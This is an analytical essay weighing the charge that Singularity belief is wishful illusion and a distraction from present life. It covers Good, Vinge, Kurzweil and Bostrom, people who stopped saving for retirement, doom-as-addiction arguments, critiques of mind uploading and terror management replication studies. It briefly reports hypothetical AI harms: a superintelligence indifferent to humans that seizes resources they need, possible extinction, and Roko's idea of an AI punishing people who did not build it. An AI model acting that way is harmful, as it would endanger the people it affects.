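# Objections to the Singularity as an Illusion and a Distraction from Present Life

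## The Singularity forecast and the three parts of the charge against it

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Some who predict it expect an end to disease, poverty and ageing. Others expect human extinction, and many take both outcomes seriously. Critics say that preoccupation with the Singularity is attachment to an illusion, and that it distracts people and societies from their present lives and problems. This objection combines several claims, which are hard to judge without knowing what the forecast is.

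### What the forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but the term is loose. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. They complain that people still use it for various kinds of capable system, with no clear way to measure progress. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and they leave out physical skill and economic value. They note that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly thought of AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. So critics and enthusiasts who disagree about how close AGI is may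 have different machines in mind.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998). Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but a single brain does much better in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

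The argument that leads from AGI to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Hendrycks and colleagues call the modern version "recursive AI", a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input.

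Writing for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a scenario in which each cycle of self-improvement is faster than the one before, so that radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. The speed depends entirely on that condition. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series takes four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If every redesign takes as long as the last, new generations arrive at an even pace. If each takes longer, because the easy improvements run out first, the process slows down. Good's argument gives a reason to expect repeated self-improvement, but it does not settle which of these cases holds, and much of the dispute over the forecast is about that.

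Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He chose the name because he thought existing models of the world would fail at that point, much as an animal could not make sense of human history. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he gave these dates because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the previous thirty years.

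The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to make the idea popular, and he also changed it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes the Singularity as a merger of humans and machines, which he expects around 2045. Tiny machines will link human brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", he predicts, and people will multiply their own intelligence millions of times. He expects an AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means communicating by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that he had already predicted in 1999 that both this and AGI would arrive by 2029. Vinge thought humanity may well end up looking on while its successors take over, whereas Kurzweil expects people to be part of the change and to no longer have to die. This is one reason critics who write about motive so often write about him.

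Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the price of computing falls exponentially. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it did in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, which fits his estimate of one every sixteen months. He uses the mathematical term "singularity" as a metaphor for people's inability to understand the resulting change, and does not claim that the rate of change will become infinite.

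Bostrom's 1998 paper uses a trend of this kind to predict a date. He estimated the brain's capacity at between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Allowing time for software and some further development, he argued that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of this century. Each input is open to challenge, and Bostrom himself doubted that the doubling trend had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

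Two other ideas often accompany the Singularity forecast. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Humanity+, the movement's main international organisation, emphasises in its definition technologies that would end ageing and greatly strengthen people's minds and bodies, and it wants these to be widely available. Mind uploading is the proposal to copy the pattern of a person's brain into a computer, so that the person, or at least something with the same memories and character, continues there. The science journalist John Horgan described it less kindly in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*: "Digitize our psyches and download them into cyberspace". People can accept one of these ideas without accepting the others. A transhumanist may doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, and someone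 who dreads one may have no wish to live in a computer.

### Hope and fear

The charge of illusion applies to both hopeful and fearful versions of the forecast, which have the same origin and often the same author. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Vinge thought that the prospect fitted "many of our happiest dreams" from one angle and looked much like his worst case from another. His worst case went beyond extinction, and he asked readers to consider how people treat animals. Even Kurzweil, whose book is mostly cheerful, writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question".

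Worry about the Singularity had become a subject of organised research by the time of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The institute said it did not know when the intelligence explosion would come and declined to predict whether it would go well. It was concerned that a powerful AI might be indifferent to people and put the scarce resources they need to live to other uses. It did not expect a robot rebellion.

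Critics can therefore press much of their case against both camps. If an intelligence explosion cannot happen, then people who expect it to make them immortal and people who fear it will cause extinction are both mistaken, and both may be neglecting their families. The psychological part of the case applies less well to the fearful camp. Wishful thinking is at least a plausible explanation for the belief of someone who hopes to live for ever. Hardly anyone wants to be exterminated, so a critic who traces the fearful belief to a wish has to find a different one, perhaps the wish to matter or to live in decisive times.

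### Truth, motive and cost

The phrase "preoccupation with an illusion" contains three claims: the forecast is false, or at least improbable; people believe it for bad reasons; and attending to it takes too much from other things. The word "illusion" blurs the first two, because in ordinary speech it means a false appearance, but Sigmund Freud used it for a belief that people hold chiefly because it fulfils a wish, whether or not it is true. The word "preoccupation" expresses the third.

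Horgan's piece for Scientific American shows how easily the claims get mixed. Kurzweil had argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent a decade or two uncovering ever deeper complexity, and that decoding the human genome had so far done little for medicine. This argument concerns truth, and a reader can check it. In the same article, Horgan mentions Kurzweil's intention to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect his dead father, and wonders whether Kurzweil now says these things to sell books and health supplements. Those remarks concern motive and have no bearing on how complicated the brain is.

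Horgan objects to the suggestion that the Singularity deserves a hearing because accomplished people believe in it. He knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a fair point, but by the same reasoning, believers' fear of death is not much evidence against the Singularity.

The three claims are logically independent, and a case for each makes this plain.

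A belief can be true even if wishful thinking caused it. According to TIME, Kurzweil takes 80 pills a day to give himself the best chance of living until technology can hold off death. If his wish to survive is the main reason he believes his prediction, and the merger he predicts does arrive in 2045, he will have been right for a poor reason.

A false forecast, on the other hand, can waste very little time. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The forecast directly took up a 58-page chapter in a technical annual and some of his readers' time, and it would be odd to say that anyone had wasted a life on it.

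A forecast may also be probable and still take up too much of a person's life. *Wait now what?*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that an "AI apocalypse" is impending and recommends the Buddhist path of letting go of hope and control and finding peace in the present moment. Its author thinks people hold on to the future too tightly, and that view does not depend on the forecast being false.

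The claims are logically independent, but they can still be evidence for or against each other. If someone badly wants a conclusion, that is a reason to recheck their arguments. How much attention is too much depends partly on how likely the event is, how much is at stake, and whether attention can change anything. The Singularity Institute accepted that last condition when it wrote that there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were predetermined. Critics who say the Singularity takes too much attention should therefore explain what that attention would otherwise achieve, and advocates should explain what it achieves now.

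The main objections draw on these claims in different proportions.

| Objection | What it relies on | If the forecast were true |
|---|---|---|
| People who wait for the future miss their present lives | Cost, to a person | The objection stands |
| Belief in the Singularity springs from wishes and the fear of death | Motive | It still describes the believer, but the belief is correct |
| The Singularity repeats religious prophecy | Motive; also truth, when critics argue from prophecies that failed | Only the part about motive survives |
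| People today are unlikely to be living at history's turning point | Truth | The conclusion is wrong, though the reasoning may have been fair on the evidence |
| Ethicists should not reason from merely imagined technologies | Cost, plus doubt that the technology is on its way | It weakens as evidence for the technology accumulates |
| Talk of superintelligence distracts from the harms of existing AI | Cost, to society | It stands wherever the talk really does displace other work |

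The comparison with prophecy, which critics often shorten to the gibe "rapture of the nerds", needs the most care because its meaning shifts easily. Someone who likens the Singularity to the Second Coming may mean that its believers have the same longings as earlier believers, or that predictions of this type have a terrible record. Only the second claim bears on whether the Singularity will happen.

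The objections that the Singularity is a distraction differ in whose attention they concern. Evans (2014), in *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*, contrasts transhumanism with Zen, which tends to direct its practitioners towards becoming "fully present and human" rather than superpowered or posthuman. People can weigh that objection against their own daily lives, and no fact about computer hardware will settle it. The objection that superintelligence crowds out present harms, such as biased or intrusive systems already in use, concerns newspapers, funders and legislatures. It assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to another, which researchers can test.

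## Waiting for the future and missing present life

Some critics object to how expecting the Singularity affects believers. They say believers put off living until it arrives and use dread of the future to avoid feelings that have little to do with AI. They also say some believers work so hard to escape death that they waste the limited life they have. Most of the evidence for these complaints is self-reported.

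### Putting life on hold

People postponed their lives until retirement, or until their children left home, long before anyone thought of superintelligence. The Singularity adds a reason to think that almost any long project is pointless. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer in the 2030s, or to have killed everyone by then, may wonder why they should spend ten years training as an oncologist.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why that reaction might be reasonable. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would lose motivation for much of what they do, including work whose benefits they would not have lived to see anyway. If he is right, much of the value of ordinary life depends on humanity having a future, and a person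 who comes to expect extinction is right to feel that some of their work matters less.

Many good things are worthwhile right away. Dinner with friends this evening is worth having whatever happens in 2035, and if little time is left, such things deserve a larger share of it. So someone who neglects friends because they believe the Singularity is near is reasoning badly, even on their own assumptions.

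The essayist Freddie deBoer urges people to make their peace with ordinary life instead of waiting for AI to rescue them from it. That advice suits people who are waiting, but those who think they can prevent a catastrophe can miss their present lives through overwork and scruple instead. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation close to LessWrong, talked over twelve years with a few hundred people who were coming to take Singularity scenarios seriously. She guessed that the process is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer knew whether they could buy a cup of hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. Others went to the beach because rest was on their to-do list, and could not enjoy it.

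### What people have changed

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left.

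*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese republication of a Business Insider report by Rob Price, describes stranger cases. An AI researcher whom Price calls Henry gives roughly even odds that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry has given up dating to concentrate on preventing this, and he donates a third of his income to AI-safety charities. In his spare time he is working on a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurised tent, stacked air filters and three years' food, which may cost less than $10,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Price that he has less money each year. Others have thrown wild parties, tried hard drugs or frozen large numbers of eggs. The Chinese writer who introduces the piece repeats a story, possibly untrue, that young AI researchers are taking up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer in a few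 years.

Henry fits the critics' picture of a man who gives up his present life for the future, but most of the others have stopped providing for the future and are spending more on the present, sometimes recklessly. If they are making a mistake, it is not the one described in the postponement argument.

People also give different reasons for doubting the value of retirement saving. Dan Hendrycks told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not putting money into a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, because he thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted quick access to his money. InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026) noted that Elon Musk also doubts the point of long-term retirement saving, but because he expects machines to create such abundance that nobody will need savings.

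Such a decision can also rest on very little evidence. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a discussion on the effective altruism movement's forum, one commenter regretted every past pension contribution. The deciding news came in a single week in early 2024, when Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora.

There is less evidence about children. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a writer who uses the name Valentine, lists remarks that Valentine keeps hearing in the community. One questions whether it is ethical to have children who probably won't grow up, and another says that nobody will live long enough to need a pension. The list is evidence of what people say socially, but it doesn't show how many have decided against having a child. The savings cases have a similar weakness, because reporters look for vivid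 examples and are unlikely to write about someone who keeps paying into a pension.

### The arithmetic of saving

Suppose a woman of 35 thinks there is a 20% chance that her retirement savings will be useless when she is 65, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is rich. Saving still has 80% of the expected benefit it would otherwise have. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, $100 grows to about $324 in thirty years, and 80% of that is $259. The 20% chance reduces the expected value of her savings as much as a fall in the yearly return from 4% to about 3.2%, which is roughly the effect of an expensive fund manager's fee.

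How far she should adjust her saving depends on *p*, the chance that the savings will be of use. Suppose she has a sum to divide between her working years and her old age, and would divide it equally without AI. Suppose also that an extra dollar matters less to her the more she already has, which economists often model with logarithmic utility. The best share to save is then *p*/(1 + *p*).

| Chance that savings will be of use | Best share to save |
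|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |

In this model, the share saved never reaches zero while there is any chance of needing the money, because having no money in old age counts as infinitely bad. A state pension or an existing account like Soares's weakens this effect, but a forecast as pessimistic as his is not enough on its own to reduce saving to zero.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), a short LessWrong thread, a commenter called Ustice reached much the same conclusion without algebra. Ustice argued that even someone who puts the chance of dying within two years at 80% should prepare for surviving, since a survivor would have decades left to pay for. Ustice was being more careful with money than before.

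There are other reasons both to spend now and to save. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* points out that nobody knows what money will buy in the 2040s, so people who dislike uncertainty will prefer to spend on experiences now. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* mentions a suggestion that people who expect AGI within a few years should save more than usual, because share prices do not yet reflect it. People who fear losing their jobs to AI also have a reason to save. Money in an American retirement account is not locked away, since the saver can usually withdraw it early by paying tax and a 10% penalty.

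The same calculation applies to other preparations for the future, such as training for a profession or looking after one's teeth. A 20% chance that the effort will come to nothing is a reason to reduce it slightly. People already accept risks of this size when they plan for old age, knowing that they may not reach it. The calculation applies less neatly to children, because childhood has value beyond preparing them for adulthood.

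### Dread as a habit

Valentine co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018. He writes that he realised in 2020 that he had been using "the fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug". His 2022 LessWrong post *Here's the Exit* offers other people a way out of this habit.

The argument does not depend on AI being safe, and Valentine repeats that he is not denying the risk. He thinks many frightened people carry a pain, unrelated to AI, that they cannot bear to feel. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it. Their bodies respond to these thoughts as if to an attacker, which makes the threat feel more real and the thinking more urgent. The distraction never resolves the pain, so they have to keep returning to these thoughts, as an alcoholic returns to drink.

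Valentine says you are not perceiving your situation accurately if your body is in a state of emergency but your survival does not depend on anything you do in the next few minutes. His remedy is to pause when thoughts of AI come up, notice for a few seconds what your body is feeling, and carry on with the day. He also makes the much bigger claim that people cannot usefully help with AI risk until they have sobered up in this way, and that those who try will make matters worse.

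Some readers recognised themselves in the description. One wrote that this would have been tremendously good advice earlier, and added that AI may still kill everyone. Another had used brooding over AI strategy as an escape, and found that stopping was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Others did not recognise themselves at all. One who thought AGI likely to wipe out humanity wrote "Mine isn't. Not even a little" about this sort of inner experience.

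One commenter challenged the test with a hypothetical case. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. No particular minute matters, yet you would be foolish to relax. Someone replied that Valentine was talking about the pounding heart, which does not help anyone work a lock. That seems right, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that a person can be in real danger, know it, and have good reason to hurry.

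The bigger claim drew stronger objections. One critic thought that people who were still coming to terms with their emotions had probably done almost all the good and important work in history. Another commenter had seen friends get stuck because they believed they had to deal with their trauma before doing anything else, and thought this belief could be as paralysing as dread of AI. The evidence is also a problem, because Valentine can explain away any reader who disagrees as an addict protecting the habit. One commenter noted that the same argument would work against a Red Sox fan. Another suggested giving two groups the same research problem, one in a mood of doom and one sober, to see which makes more progress. Either result would be better evidence about the claim than any number of testimonies.

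By 2025 Valentine was more tentative. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* he guessed that very early childhood pain colours how some clever people see the whole world, but said he was not sure this was happening. He asked LessWrong to reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in 2025. The first commenter objected that most people with reasonably short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little. This is a reasonable answer to his choice of year, but it also illustrates his worry that the deadline will keep moving.

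Advocates often advise each other on living with such expectations, and their critics would approve of much of the advice. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* repeats an earlier list that includes being gentle with yourself and not acting rashly, but concedes that this does not fully answer the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything within a decade or two. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a commenter compares the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis. The commenter went to counselling, found that antidepressants helped, and moved to a career in AI. They were still saving for retirement, but were also spending more freely and throwing more parties with loved ones.

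Soares referred to C. S. Lewis's essay *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), in which Lewis told readers that if the bomb was coming, it should find them doing sensible and human things, such as playing tennis, and not huddling in fear. Gioino quoted Soares as amending this to "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Both men think dread is a poor way to spend the time, but Soares counts political work among the sensible things to do. Whether he is right depends on whether lobbying can change the outcome.

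### Hope and despair in the field

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the people themselves, at a two-day transhumanist conference and on the forum LessWrong. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised the conference at an old British university. About 50 to 60 people came on the busier day, mostly young white men, and Singler joined a discussion group as a newcomer. On LessWrong, she mainly read without posting. She kept the conference and the forum's ordinary users anonymous. She calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, meaning that she records when people express fear, what form it takes and what in their culture shapes it.

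The conference was Singler's example of hope. One speaker, whom she calls E, told the audience that they had a strong ethical duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, if necessary by altering people so that they are happier from birth. The discussion then turned to a posthuman future in space. By Singler's account, the speakers treated the Earth as disposable and did not address the environmental damage that a much larger population would do. Critics could cite this as a clear case of people overlooking the present world. But E was impatient, and wanted young academics to do more than write journal articles because he thought suffering needed to end now.

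Singler's example of despair dates from 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, banned the subject and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. She found people still discussing the idea on Twitter in 2018, including one who would choose not to have children if an AI were going to torment them.

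She concludes that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair, because people who long for a world without suffering are distressed by the world they have. That is plausible, but it would also be true of most reformers and doctors. The hopeful and despairing groups also both turned their feelings into calls for action or money, so neither was simply waiting. Her material, from one conference and one forum, can show what forms hope and fear take among people like these, but not how many believers are anxious, whether the belief made them so, or whether they neglect their families more than other people do.

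### Whether a life needs an end

Some critics object to the wish for more life. They hold that limits give a life its shape, so a person who struggles to remove those limits damages the life they want more of.

Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that people take things seriously because their days are limited. With endless time, he argued, they would have less reason to commit themselves to anything, and if they could not die, they could not show courage by risking their lives.

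The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a related conclusion in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), using a play about a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and is so bored that she has become cold. If her character stays fixed, he argued, everything that could happen to someone like her has already happened. If it changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why the original woman should care about the life of the person she becomes. But Williams thought that death is usually a misfortune, because it cuts off people who still have things they want to do, so his argument against living forever gives nobody a reason to die at eighty.

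Kurzweil dismisses the praise of mortality as a "deathist meme". He thinks people had to find something good to say about death while they could do nothing about it, and that the habit is no longer useful. This may well be how the praise arose, but Kass's claim about commitment could be true even if everyone who believes it, including Kass, took it up for comfort.

Nick Bostrom answers Kass more directly in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon representing ageing demands thousands of people to eat every day. The kingdom cannot fight it, so wise men say the dragon is part of the natural order, and the king's officials concentrate on making sure the trains that deliver the victims run on time. When engineers finally think they can build a missile that would kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of human life is a blessing, which is Kass's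 view. The missile works, and the king grieves for everyone who died while his people delayed.

The fable is good at exposing arguments that people would never accept about a death with a visible cause, such as the claim that leukaemia gives a patient's life its shape. It is less useful to someone deciding how to live, because the missile in the story works. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter from a possible future being, who asks a human of today to recall their best moment and tells them that life could be incomparably better than that. A critic will say that the letter teaches people to see their own lives as a poor early version of a better life. Bostrom could answer that he starts from joys people already have and wants more of them.

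The remaining practical objection is that trying to prolong life can use it up. Suppose someone spends two of their sixteen waking hours on diets, tests and treatments every day for forty years. That comes to five years of waking life. Unless they enjoy the routine, it has to add more than five good years for them to gain anything. Swallowing Kurzweil's eighty pills takes much less than two hours, so if his plan wastes his life, it must do so by taking up his attention rather than his time.

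### When the future reaches the workplace

This advice about returning to the present assumes that people can turn away from AI and find ordinary life much as they left it, but by the autumn of 2026 this was no longer true for young mathematicians.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematics doctoral students at MIT, published the survey *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* that October. According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department. It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions replied.

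Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, and that some had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to finish it first. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, but 凤凰网 reports that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, often for fear of falling behind.

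These figures need care because respondents chose to take part, and worried people had more reason to do so. A fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%, so the headline number doesn't show how many will leave. Respondents were not asked why their chances of staying had changed, though their answers about changed plans suggest that AI was a large part of it. On the other hand, they replied before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

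For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI talked to more than twenty mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession should care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding and explaining mathematics. They think mathematicians would have to change how they work even if AI progress stopped today.

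The survey undermines the assumption that thinking about AI takes people away from their own lives. A doctoral student who must decide this winter whether to apply for another three years of research has to form some view of what AI will be able to do by the end of them. Critics blame drained motivation on an illusion, but it also appeared among respondents whose problems machines really were solving. These findings do not vindicate the Singularity, because respondents were reacting largely to tools they already used, which did not require believing in an intelligence explosion.

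## Wishful belief and the fear of death

Critics accuse people of wishful thinking when they expect machines to free them from death. The charge doesn't apply to the young mathematicians in the MIT survey, who worried that machines would overtake them. Whether it is fair depends on why people believe in the Singularity, which psychologists can study, and on whether their reasons should affect what others think.

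### What Freud meant by an illusion

Sigmund Freud explained his use of the word "illusion" in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), a short book about religion. He thought adults never quite outgrow the helplessness of childhood, and that they imagine a divine father because they still want the protection a father gave them. Belief in an afterlife satisfies the further wish that life should not stop. Freud called such beliefs illusions because they come from wishes, and an illusion in this sense need not be false. Columbus was under an illusion when he thought he had found a new sea route to India, because he badly wanted to find one. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was only an error, since he had no special wish for it to be true.

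An illusion can be true. A poor girl may believe that a prince will come and fetch her, and Freud noted that this has occasionally happened. He found it hard to think of other examples, but suggested the alchemists' belief that they could turn base metals into gold, since chemists no longer thought this impossible. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements, at a cost far above the price of gold. The alchemists' greed explains why they believed in transmutation, but it had no bearing on whether it was possible.

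Freud sometimes treated the wish behind a belief as a reason to doubt it. He granted that a God and an afterlife would be welcome, but he found it odd that the world should be arranged "just as we should wish it". Many critics of the Singularity share this suspicion. It is reasonable because most ways the universe could be would not suit people particularly well, so a story that suits them perfectly is more likely to be one they made up.

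Near the end of the book, Freud admitted that his own hopes for science might be illusions too, but he thought that people like him would give up their hopes if experience showed they were mistaken. Only some believers in the Singularity can pass this test. Kurzweil's prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 can soon be checked, but the hope that some future machine will bring back the dead has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

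### Uploading as a remedy for death

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2012), in *Software Immortals*, applied Freud's idea to this second kind of hope. She calls the belief that people will live on after death as software run by superintelligent machines "techno-supernaturalism", and counts Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler among its adherents. She cites Freud's view that people believe in an afterlife to "exorcise the terrors of nature", and a modern successor, terror management theory, whose proponents think the awareness of death would be crippling without beliefs to protect people from it. She suggests that the Singularity can be seen as a new treatment for the same anxiety, one that relies on AI and neuroscience instead of revelation.

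Proudfoot discusses motive only at the end of her chapter, after arguing at length that the promise of survival is badly supported. Her main argument is against what Kurzweil calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives if a computer runs that pattern. Suppose Anna dies and somebody starts two copies of her pattern, one living on the web and the other in a robot on a faraway star. According to patternism, both copies are Anna, so they are the same person even though they have different experiences in different places. If neither copy is Anna, she has not survived.

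Making only one copy does not solve the problem, because whether that copy is Anna can hardly depend on whether someone makes another. A patternist could say that what matters is having a successor who is enough like you, whether or not that successor is you. Proudfoot replies that in that case, whatever survives your death is not you.

Kurzweil knows about this difficulty. He accepts that a copy made while he is alive would be somebody else, even if the original Kurzweil then died, but he remains a patternist. Proudfoot calls this faith, in Voltaire's sense of believing what seems false to one's own understanding. That is a little harsh, because philosophers often keep a theory with a known problem when the alternatives have problems too. But few of them have as much to gain from their theory as Kurzweil does. When the arguments are unclear and one answer is far more comforting than the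 others, people can easily accept it because they want it to be true.

Proudfoot has similar doubts about resurrection. Even a vast intelligence would have to work out the details of dead people's lives from traces that fit many possible pasts. It would also have to want to bring those people back, and she sees no reason to assume it would feel more obligation to humans than humans feel to millipedes.

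These objections do not count against the prediction that someone will build a superintelligence. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not involve surviving death, and Proudfoot says in a footnote that her psychological explanation does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis.

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist whose reply appears with her chapter, found terror management a plausible but perhaps unnecessary explanation. He argued that the idea of an afterlife is so pervasive that even a staunch atheist may be tempted to reinterpret it scientifically. If he is right, Moravec's hopes may come more from the culture around him than from an unusual fear of death.

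Heylighen dismissed the argument about copies as "analytic nitpicking", because people's ordinary idea of identity is vague and shifting. His own objection to uploading was that the revived person would lack the original's body and surroundings. He accepted much of Proudfoot's account of why people believe in technological immortality, but he thought people could in principle become immortal by gradually replacing parts of their bodies with electronics, provided they could still sense and act on the world.

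The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied this diagnosis to Silicon Valley in a Financial Times article, *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (2017). He argues that humans are the only animals that know they will die, and that this knowledge clashes with a deep feeling that they must never die. He describes religion as an early remedy and transhumanism as the latest, a "metaphysical placebo" that also helps companies sell technology.

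A doctor who calls a pill a placebo has to know that it contains no active ingredient. Metzinger's evidence is that all people eventually die, which doesn't show how long medicine might postpone their deaths or whether uploading would work. His list of remedies for the fear of death is also long. It includes nationalism, communism, complacent secular humanism and the wish to write a book that people will still read centuries from now. If so much of what people care about is a way of coping with death, it is not surprising that transhumanism is too, and this does not make it less credible than the rest.

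### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Psychologists developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, and have tested it in hundreds of experiments. According to *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, the theory describes two main defences. People can seek literal immortality by believing in an afterlife, or symbolic immortality by attaching themselves to a culture.

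If culture protects people from the fear of death, then reminding them of death should make them defend their culture more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard test. Some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Others write about something else, such as watching television or dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, because the theorists think people suppress thoughts of death at first and become defensive only later. Finally, the participants, who are often American, rate the author of an essay that criticises the United States. Those who wrote about death should like the author less.

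The results looked impressive for a long time. A pooled analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and responding defensively. If that were right, a typical person who had written about death would be more defensive than about 77% of those who had not.

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce one of the classic experiments with 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts in the theory had approved, and others designed their own. Neither approach produced the effect. The final estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. An effect of 0.07 would make the typical person reminded of death more defensive than about 53% of people who weren't reminded, compared with 50% if the reminder had no effect. Klein and colleagues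 concluded that the original finding was a false positive, or that the conditions for it are not understood or no longer exist.

Three researchers, one of them a founder of the theory, objected that the team had not kept to its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When they dropped the smaller samples, they found a significant effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules for whom to include. In 43 of them, the data favoured no effect, by odds of up to about 17 to 1. In the other two, the data favoured an effect by less than 2 to 1. The strictest version of the critics' rules left only 225 people, about a tenth of the sample, too few to settle the question.

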